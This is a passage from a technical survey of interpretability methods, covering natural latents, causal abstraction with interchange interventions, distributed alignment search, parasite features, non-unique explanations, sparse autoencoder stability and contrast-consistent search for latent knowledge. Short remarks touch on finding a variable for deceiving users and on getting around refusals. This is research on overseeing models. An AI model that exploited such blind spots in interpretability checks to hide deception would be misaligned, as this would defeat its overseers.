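| 10 | 0.003 bits | 0.005 bits |

The guarantee is almost worthless with one flip per batch, but with ten, any variable that fully explains the connection between the batches nearly determines which coin was flipped.

Wentworth and Lorell work out a harder case, in which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely and each batch has 1,000 flips. The redundant variable is whether most flips in the first batch are heads. Seeing only the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority, mainly because of coins that are close to fair. The bias mediates exactly, so it must determine the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The reverse does not hold, because the majority does not mediate and so is not a natural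 latent. If one batch has 900 heads, the other probably has about 900 too, which someone who knew only the majority could not predict.

The theorem assumes that the agents make exactly the same predictions. In a 2024 post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell describe this as a potential weakness. A concept that people care about may also fail the redundancy condition if no single part of the data comes close to determining it.

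### What takes the place of the variable set

| | Finite factored sets | Natural latents |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher supplies | A finite set of outcomes and their probabilities | A division of the data into parts, and their joint probabilities |
| Main assumption | Independent factors, with no coincidental independencies | The other agent's latent variable explains all dependence between the parts |
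| Result | Which variables are before which | A latent variable that the other agent's determines |

Finite factored sets come closer to doing without a choice of variables, since they treat every partition of the outcomes alike, but the researcher still has to decide which outcomes to distinguish. Natural latents depend on how the researcher divides the data. If the parts of the noisy copy are A and D, they are independent, so a constant is trivially a natural latent. If the parts are A and B, no exact natural latent exists, because the bits are dependent but share no feature that each determines with certainty. The theorem also doesn't establish causal order, because a mediator can be either a common cause of the two parts or one of the parts itself.

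Both proposals remain mostly theoretical. Garrabrant told Filan in 2021 that he had only "a couple proofs of concept" for inferring order, and that the method made most sense for trials that could be repeated a very large number of times. Garrabrant's paper works through examples with two and three bits. It leaves open whether any algorithm can always decide if a given list of orthogonality facts implies that one variable is before another. Garrabrant and colleagues express interest in using factored sets to interpret neural networks but do not develop the idea.

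*Calculating natural latents via resampling* discusses how to compute natural latents from a probability distribution, using a stronger redundancy condition that requires each part of the data to give about as much information about the latent variable as all the data together. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for the coin with an unknown bias, but they do not test the method on real data. They note that even where a translation between two agents' concepts must exist, the agents still have to find out which words refer to which latent variables.

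## Mapping a network's activations to the variables of an algorithm

A researcher studying a trained neural network can record every activation, set any of them to any value and run the rest of the network. It is harder to choose which variables to use to describe the network. A layer may have thousands of activations, whereas an algorithm that a person can follow has a handful of variables, such as whether two objects match. To show that the network carries out the algorithm, the researcher has to specify which activations correspond to each variable, then check that intervening on those activations has the same effect as intervening on the variable.

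### Causal abstraction

Researchers start by treating both the network and the algorithm as causal models. The network's variables are its activations, and each has an equation that computes it from the previous layer. Causal abstraction then requires two translations from the network to the algorithm, τ for states and ω for interventions. For every intervention i on the network that ω covers,

τ(the network's state after i) = the algorithm's state after ω(i).

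Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this condition does not specify where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each of the algorithm's variables a separate group of activations and a rule for calculating the variable's value from that group. Some activations may belong to no group.

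Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to look at two pairs of objects and answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair matches, and answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

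The network has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and its first hidden layer has four units:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0; otherwise one of them is 1. The second pair affects h₃ and h₄ in the same way. With a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄, the remaining layers compute y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)). The network's answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if it is larger. B₁ corresponds to h₁ and h₂ together, and its value is "same" when they are equal. B₂ corresponds to h₃ and h₄. The second hidden layer has four more units, which correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

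### Swapping a value between two runs

The usual way to test such a correspondence is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and copies the activations mapped to one variable from the source run into the base run. After the network finishes its computation, the researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the two answers.

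| Run | Input pairs | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 1 and 1 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | No | No |
| Source | 1 1 and 0 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | No | No |
| Base, with B₁ from the source | 0 1 and 1 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

In the algorithm, the swap changes B₁ to "same" and leaves B₂ at "same", so the output becomes "yes". The network's output also becomes "yes", although it was "no" for both inputs before the swap. The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source, and the network's output matches the algorithm's on all of them. The interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps on which the two outputs match, is therefore 100%.

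This test would detect a wrong correspondence. If the researcher had matched B₁ with h₁ alone, the swap in the table would have replaced a 0 with another 0. The network would still have output "no", while the algorithm would have output "yes".

### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers who trained a network on the equality task could not find separate groups of units for B₁ and B₂. They did find the variables after rotating the activations of a layer, which means describing them in new coordinates that each mix many units. Atticus Geiger and several co-authors developed a method for learning such a rotation, distributed alignment search:

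1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions, k, in which to look for the variable.
2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, work out the algorithm's answer to the base input when the variable has its value from the source.
3. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer. Rotate both sets of activations, replace k of the base's new coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish.
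4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights do not change.
5. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

Suppose a layer has two activations, k is 1, and the search has found the direction (0.6, 0.8). The base activations (5, 0) have coordinate 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3 along this direction, and the source activations (0, 10) have coordinate 8. Swapping in the source's coordinate moves the base activations by 5 along this direction, to (8, 4). The coordinate at right angles stays at −4. Both activations have changed, so this is an intervention on a single variable only in the rotated coordinates, just as moving both of Spirtes's particles could count as changing one mixture of their positions.

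Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied the method to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. With k = 256, they could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the other partial sums, but no partial sum was fully accurate. They concluded that the model represents different quantities for different inputs in these layers, and proposed describing it with several algorithms, each for some of the inputs. The more inputs such a description covers, the less accurate it tends to be.

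The variable for the total scored 100% at every layer, including early layers where the model had not yet added anything. An algorithm whose only internal variable is the final answer is trivial, because any swap that carries over everything affecting the answer passes the test. A high score is therefore informative only if the algorithm could easily have failed.

### What an unrestricted map can do

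The rotation is one kind of alignment map, the function that links activations to the variables of the algorithm. The general definition requires only that the change of coordinates be invertible, so it could also bend and fold the space in complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no further restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

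- The possible inputs are countable, as with text or digital images.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always lead to different activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer is the clear winner for some setting of the activations.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
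- The network solves the task.

They argue that these conditions are reasonable for modern language models. They prove that transformers, the usual design of such models, meet the second condition with probability 1 when the weights are random and rounding is ignored. The third can fail in theory when a model has a large vocabulary, but earlier work suggests that it usually holds in practice.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time:

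1. Ordinary runs produce only countably many patterns of activations at a layer, even counting runs with swaps in earlier layers. The space of possible activations is uncountable. There is therefore enough room to give each pattern a different value on every new coordinate, so that any single coordinate identifies the whole pattern. In particular, it reveals what value the algorithm's variable should have.
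2. A swap combines coordinates from different runs. If no ordinary run produces this combination, the map is free to translate it back into any activations that are not already in use.
3. The combination contains enough information to work out the algorithm's answer after the swap. The map translates it into activations from which the network gives this answer. Slightly changing the activations does not change a clear winner, so there are uncountably many suitable choices, and each combination can have its own.

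For the equality task, such a map could work like a lookup table. One entry would take the base 0 1 and 1 1, with B₁ from the source 1 1 and 0 1, and return activations that make the network answer "yes". The network would not need to compare the first two objects, because the map itself carries out the algorithm.

This leads to what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only simple maps, they may miss variables that the network uses but encodes in a complicated way. If they allow every map, a match is no evidence about the network. The theorem does not show that anyone could learn the required map from limited data, and Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

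### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

They therefore tested how well learned maps work in practice. The first experiment used the equality task with four objects, each a list of four numbers. The network was small, with three layers of 16 units, and answered over 99% of questions correctly. They compared a map that used groups of single units, a map that used a rotation, and a non-linear map that used a separate neural network designed to be invertible.

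Single units generally gave the lowest accuracy. With the rotation, accuracy for the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that these variables are present in the earlier layers and then disappear. With the non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. A researcher using only rotations would conclude that the variables have a specific location in the network, but one using the non-linear map would not.

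The non-linear map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. But all three kinds of map scored only about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object into an internal variable. Sutter and colleagues attribute the non-linear map's low score to its limited capacity, since further tests suggested that the activations contained the first object's identity.

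The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each prompt mentioned two people and then had one of them give something to the other, as in "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". In the algorithm, an internal variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, and the answer is the other person.

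Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet an eight-layer non-linear map matched the algorithm to models of every size. It scored 100% on models with random weights, but lower on the two smallest models once they were trained. The theorem does not cover models that fail the task, so the experiments go beyond it.

For the largest model, the researchers repeated the search at different stages of training. The model started to get the task right around step 3,000.

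| Alignment map | Accuracy over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, even before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear (a rotation) | Roughly follows the model's own performance, and nearly perfect only at the end |

Training therefore made it possible to find the algorithm's variable with simpler maps, and the method can detect that change. But from the eight-layer result alone, a reader could not tell a model that had learned the task from one with random weights.

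### Which maps should count?

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means to carry out an algorithm, but their account is relative to a class of permitted maps. To show why the class matters, they give another circuit for the equality task. It computes two variables directly from all four inputs: D₁, whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer. No part of the circuit computes whether the second pair matches. But D₁ and D₂ together determine this, so an invertible change of variables turns the circuit into the algorithm with B₁ and B₂.

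The noisy copy involved a similar change of variables. To set B₁ and leave B₂ alone, an experimenter has to replace the mechanisms of both D₁ and D₂. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask whether we should say that this circuit carries out the algorithm. They think the answer should depend on what a computational explanation is for, and that permitted maps might have to correspond to meaningful operations on the parts of the system that represent something. On this view, the theorem about unrestricted maps is a reason to restrict which maps are allowed, not to abandon causal abstraction.

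Researchers most often restrict the map to be linear. They have used linear maps to locate variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, board games and grammar. If a linear map can extract a variable, later layers can probably extract it easily too. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map.

The main argument against assuming linearity is that networks compute non-linear functions, so there is no general reason for them to store everything linearly. Some small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols store them non-linearly, with a vector's direction encoding a symbol and its length encoding the symbol's position. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, but this is weaker evidence against linearity because some researchers count a feature with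 several dimensions as linear if it behaves linearly under addition and scaling.

The Pythia results do not settle the question either. Sutter, Minder and colleagues are inclined to take them as support for linearity because the linear map's accuracy follows the model's own performance, but they say they cannot justify this intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

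### False matches with linear maps

Linear maps can also match a network to an algorithm that it does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are", and imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything the model does.

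Let g be the new neuron's value, −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Let n be the activation that controls the verb, where a negative value gives "is" and a positive one "are". Both subjects are singular, so suppose n is −0.5 for each of them. A rotation can replace g and n with their sum and difference, apart from a scale factor. The researcher now takes "the man" as the base and copies the sum from "the woman":

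| | g | n | g + n | g − n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "the man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| Source: "the woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| Base, with the sum from the source | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

Copying the sum from "the woman" to "the man" makes the verb plural, and copying it from "the man" to "the woman" keeps the verb singular. Both results fit an algorithm in which men take singular verbs and women take plural ones, although the model follows no such rule. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the sum a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

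An invertible linear map can provably join two such directions whenever the inputs form clusters that are tight enough relative to their distance from the boundary between outputs. The map can stretch the space, so even a small difference in gender can produce a large shift in the verb. A second theorem, with stricter conditions, covers rotations.

They then searched for parasite features in real models. Their map rotates all the activations and then applies a general linear map to just two coordinates, so it is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia-1b, this was enough to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. That result is implausible, but the second case is harder to dismiss.

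Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A plausible algorithm for this has a variable for whether to carry a one. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, then swapping this variable should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find the variable with rotations. With the more flexible map, later researchers found something that passed the test with high accuracy.

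Two further checks suggest that it was a parasite. In the first, the researchers moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space that the map had picked out and recorded how the answers changed. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by 10. They then did the same for a rule that the model does follow, that singular subjects take singular verbs. There, each input lay in the region that produced its own output, and a single direction could both separate the inputs and change the output.

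Second, they removed the two dimensions. Accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. A model that relied on these dimensions to carry ones should have done much worse, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. They could also use the carry direction to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying. The model could still have a carry variable that it encodes non-linearly.

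### Other safeguards

Researchers could report the simplest map that reaches a given accuracy. This would distinguish the trained Pythia model from the untrained one, since only the trained model matched the algorithm under a simple map. But researchers have no agreed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out that the same problem arose with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a feature from activations. Researchers proposed measuring accuracy at each level of complexity, favouring probes with short descriptions, or checking how much a probe could memorise, but they never settled the debate. The carry example also shows that even a very simple map can produce a false match.

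Testing on new data helps if the data are different enough. The maps that scored 100% on untrained language models were tested on new pairs of prompts, but these contained names from the training set. When the training and test prompts had no names in common, accuracy was low. A lookup table would fail in the same way, so researchers should hold out whole categories of input and not only individual examples. But this does not protect against parasite features, because the two directions do exist in the activations. The maps in both of Sutter, Yao and colleagues' experiments worked on held-out data.

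Comparing the trained model's score with an untrained network's shows how much of the score comes from the map. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that without a precise target, even well-designed metrics can validate structure no different from a random baseline. For the eight-layer map on Pythia, the comparison would show that the high score is uninformative, but for the linear map, the trained model scores much higher than the untrained one. A parasite feature could pass this test too, since training can create both directions it combines.

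Joshi and colleagues also recommend making weaker claims. In their example, if changing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, the experiment supports the claim that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. It does not establish that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new attempts to get around the refusal. They want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow, and which other explanations would fit the same results. Several algorithms may fit one network, for example. Researchers using distributed alignment search would have to state which maps they permit.

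### The dispute over patched subspaces

An earlier dispute, in 2024, was about whether patching, which swaps a subspace between runs, reveals the variable that a model uses. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange, Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" that involves two directions at right angles. One distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output, because it lies in the null space of the later layers. The other is dormant, so it does not vary between ordinary inputs, but it would change the output if activated. A swap along a diagonal between the two activates the dormant direction, and the output changes as predicted, although the model normally computes it in another way.

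Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, replied that using the null space does not make an intervention misleading. Suppose that an earlier layer encodes a variable by changing two activations together, and a later layer reads only the second, so the change to the first lies in the null space. A swap that changes both activations still reproduces exactly what happens when the variable changes in an ordinary run. Wu and colleagues also argued that the supposed illusions could be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a swap, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality.

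Sutter, Yao and colleagues returned to the dispute in November 2026. In their account, a match is false if the map joins two directions that the model processes independently. The two directions need not be at right angles, and neither has to be inactive or dormant in ordinary runs. They treat Makelov and colleagues' illusions as a special case of parasite features, but their own objection does not rest on the null space.

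The disagreement then depends on what "independently" means. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to define for a neural network, but suggest that either of two conditions should usually be enough: the two features are conceptually and causally unrelated in the training data, or moving along the first direction does not affect where the boundary lies on the second. The first condition clearly holds for a subject's gender and the verb's number, because English grammar does not connect them. It does not hold for carrying, since whether the ones digits add up to more than 9 should affect the tens digit. For carrying, the argument that the match is false therefore depends on the geometry of the two directions and on the small effect of removing them.

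## Testing whether an interpretation is unique

Even when an algorithm fits a network under a given alignment map, another algorithm may fit equally well, and so may the same algorithm matched to different activations. A researcher can check for rivals in four steps:

1. Fix the behaviour that needs explaining and the tests that an interpretation has to pass.
2. Look for other interpretations that pass, for example by trying other algorithms, other groups of activations or another random starting point.
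3. Find an intervention on which the candidates disagree, and carry it out on the network.
4. If several candidates survive, claim only what they agree on.

For example, suppose a network computes XOR, which means that it answers "yes" if exactly one of two bits is 1. It has two hidden units, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and it answers "yes" if h₁ − 2h₂ is above 0.5. In one interpretation, h₁ records whether at least one bit is 1, h₂ records whether both are, and the answer is "yes" if the first is true and the second is not. In a rival interpretation, h₁ alone records whether exactly one bit is 1, since it equals 1 in that case and 0 or 2 otherwise. Both interpretations give the right answer for all four inputs, but a swap separates them:

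| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | Network | First interpretation | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No | No |
| Source: 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No | No | No |
| Base, with h₁ from the source | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |

The first interpretation also passes every other single-unit swap. The third step was enough to reject the rival here, but it often leaves many candidates.

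### Searching small networks for every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then tried two common strategies for explaining it.

The first strategy starts with a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour. The first step was to run every candidate circuit as a separate network and keep those that made no mistakes. The second was to look for ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every unit in each remaining circuit so that the gates always agreed with the activations. The second strategy starts with an algorithm. This meant taking two algorithms for XOR, trying to match their variables to every possible group of units, and keeping the matches with an interchange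 intervention accuracy of 100%.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each. The second found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. More than 45,000 explanations passed in total. Most were incompatible, meaning that they differed in the algorithm or in its location in the network.

The number is large partly because a single unit can be interpreted in several ways. If a unit's activation is 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many input bits are 1, a cut-off between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a cut-off between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The data do not determine the cut-off, but the choice limits which gates can come later in the circuit.

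As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates did not reduce it significantly further. Preferring simpler or sparser explanations still left more than one.

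Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, each of which can be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers. These tasks are still far simpler than what language models do. The researchers accept that the problem might disappear in larger models, but think someone would have to show why.

### Does an explanation need to be unique?

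Méloux and colleagues do not insist that an explanation be unique. One could require only that it predict what a network does and help people control it. Wu and colleagues defended their method partly on these grounds in the dispute over patched subspaces. Physics also has theories that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions, such as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics.

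This defence is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model and has tested the interventions they plan to use. It does not extend to untested interventions. In the XOR example, the rival was right about every ordinary input but wrong about the effect of changing h₁. The defence also gives little support to claims that something is absent, because one successful interpretation of a model might have no variable for deceiving users while another has one.

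For researchers who do want a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to give causal reasons for leaving out any component. They are not sure that uniqueness is achievable even with such criteria.

### Do feature dictionaries contain the same features?

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to get variables without first proposing an algorithm. Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary of directions, called features, and approximate each pattern of activations as a sum of a few features. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and some hoped that a large enough one would contain a network's true features.

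Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an example of why an interpretation might not be unique. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A dictionary with nine can have a feature for each combination, so a blue square needs only one active feature. Training rewards descriptions that use few features, so it favours the combinations. The choice affects which interventions are available, because removing "blue" leaves the shape in place, while removing "blue square" removes the shape along with the colour.

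"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares feature dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2 small by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If a feature improved the smaller dictionary's approximation of the model's activations, it contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

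Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the features of a dictionary with 49,152 entries, to see whether the features could be broken down further. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the features, so the breakdown was far from complete. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task.

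Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They assume that every pattern of activations is an exact sum of at most K features from some well-behaved dictionary, and that the inputs are varied enough. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe all the patterns exactly with fewer than K features per input. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K features for some inputs.

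The coloured shapes do not contradict this theorem because they do not meet its requirement that every combination of K features occur with freely varying strengths. In the example, a shape is never both blue and red, and each feature is either present or absent, with no variation in strength. Whether language models meet the requirement is an empirical question.

The theory also predicts that larger dictionaries keep the most common true features and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two large models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 features had a match in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072, while the rest did not. This is much more stability than we would expect if features kept splitting as dictionaries grew.

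Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features did much more damage to the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words.

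Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same subspace of the activations in every run. In a simulation with known features, those that shared a two-dimensional subspace reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others reappeared almost always. This resembles the rotated latent variables in the two-sensor example, where the data determined the space but not the axes. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this ambiguity explains every unstable feature.

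Repeating the training also helps check whether a feature reflects anything the network has learned. In dictionaries trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although automatically written explanations could still score highly. The shares depend on what counts as a match. Gerasimov and colleagues compare the directions a dictionary adds up, whereas *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also reports a stricter count that requires the weights for detecting a feature to match.

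### A search for knowledge that any feature can pass

An earlier case shows how a test can fail to single out the variable a researcher wants. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a method for finding out what a model knows without telling it the right answers. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher makes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". A probe reads the model's activations on each text and outputs a probability that the text is true. Training minimises the average of

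[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The first term is 0 if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is 0 if one of them is 0. The idea was that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve a perfect score. For example, a probe could assign p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 to questions with an even number of letters, and p(yes) = 0 and p(no) = 1 to the others. Both terms are then 0 for every question, although the probe has nothing to do with truth. A second theorem shows that, under a slightly corrected version of the formula, any probe can be converted into one for an arbitrary feature without changing its score.

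The theorems do not show that training will find such a probe, or that a simple probe can read every feature from the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, the task was to tell whether film reviews were positive, and they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes instead predicted perfectly which word had been added.

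In another experiment, the prompt mentioned what a character, Alice, thought of the review, and the probes predicted her opinion. They may only have detected whether her answer matched the one at the end of the text. Two standard methods that do not use consistency also predicted the added word and Alice's opinion, which suggests that the methods find whatever feature is most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have trouble separating a model's own knowledge from the beliefs of people it simulates, since these beliefs can be just as consistent.

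Later work has tried to remove the distractions or has tested newer methods. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises them to remove prominent features that are not knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a different method, but it failed when the desired concept was not prominent, for example when the "better" of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), every method lost accuracy when another feature was very prominent. When the task was to label comments as sexually explicit or not, all but one of the methods gave labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

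Researchers can easily test whether an interpretation is unique by deliberately adding an irrelevant feature. If the method finds that feature, its score was not evidence that it had found the right one.

### Which changes of representation are safe?

Some ambiguity is harmless. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger consider representations whose coordinates fall into blocks, where each block determines one concept. Block-level identifiability leaves the coordinates inside each block undetermined, so they ask whether a concept keeps its causal meaning when those coordinates change.

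An invertible re-description provably preserves every abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it does no more than change coordinates inside each block and then reorder the coordinates. An abstraction is preserved when each concept still depends only on its own block, and setting the concept still means setting that block to fixed values. The researcher has to keep track of where each block has moved.

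A change that mixes blocks can break both conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be two bits, each a block of its own with its own concept. Now replace X₁ with Y₁, which is 1 if the bits differ, and keep X₂ under the name Y₂. This is the same change of variables as in the noisy copy. Consider setting X₁ to 0 and leaving X₂ alone:

| X₁, X₂ before | X₁, X₂ after | Y₁, Y₂ before | Y₁, Y₂ after |
|---|---|---|---|
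| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the new variables, the operation copies Y₂ into Y₁, setting Y₁ to 0 in one case and to 1 in the other, so it is no longer an intervention that sets a variable to a constant. The first concept now depends on both Y₁ and Y₂. The blocks therefore no longer correspond to the concepts, although predictions about fully described actions stay the same.

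The guarantee covers all abstractions built on the blocks, so a change that it excludes can still preserve a particular abstraction. For example, take four bits in two blocks of two, where each concept is whether the bits in its block differ. Flipping both bits in the first block whenever the third bit is 1 mixes the blocks, but it does not change whether the first two bits differ, so both concepts keep their values.

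The theorem assumes that the models are deterministic, that the blocks and the abstraction are known and exact, and that interventions set whole blocks. It gives researchers a reason to intervene on a reproducible subspace as a whole rather than on its unstable features, but they would still have to show that the subspace corresponds to a single concept.

Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the theorem with artificial data generated from two pairs of factors. They trained a reference autoencoder and ten others, each with two blocks. The reference and four of the others reproduced the data accurately, so they kept those five. They then changed one factor by editing a block in the reference model and translated the edit into the other four.

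Several block values can represent the same factor value, so the researchers chose the one closest to the original. The edited outputs were close to what the true generator would have produced, with a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reproducing unedited data. The conditions were favourable because the autoencoders' design matched the generator and the researchers used labelled examples to identify which block represented which factor.

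### Discovering and comparing abstractions

Someone still has to propose the concepts. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn them from measurements of the detailed system. They assume that the system's variables influence each other only through a small number of hidden factors, and prove that under this assumption the factors form a causal abstraction of the system.

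The proof that the factors' connections are identifiable also assumes that each factor has "anchors", meaning at least one variable that influences only this factor and at least one that only this factor influences. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables these are, but must supply the number of factors. Each factor's values can still be relabelled. The proof also needs the Markov and faithfulness conditions, and faithfulness may fail in a neural network because activations are exact functions of earlier ones.

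The recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true factors on artificial systems where theory predicts recovery up to scale and shift. Saulus and colleagues also trained five small networks to tell whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6, and looked for three factors in each network's 96 activations. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The evidence for divisibility by 3 was weaker, at 0.32 on a measure that also detects non-linear relationships. Unrelated controls, such as divisibility by 7, scored at most 0.14 on that measure. The researchers note that a low score could mean the network uses a different strategy.

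Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an interpretation without stating what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For each network, they make variants by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of its own original than to those of the other network, measuring similarity by how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other. If there is no consistent difference, the two networks get a score near 1.

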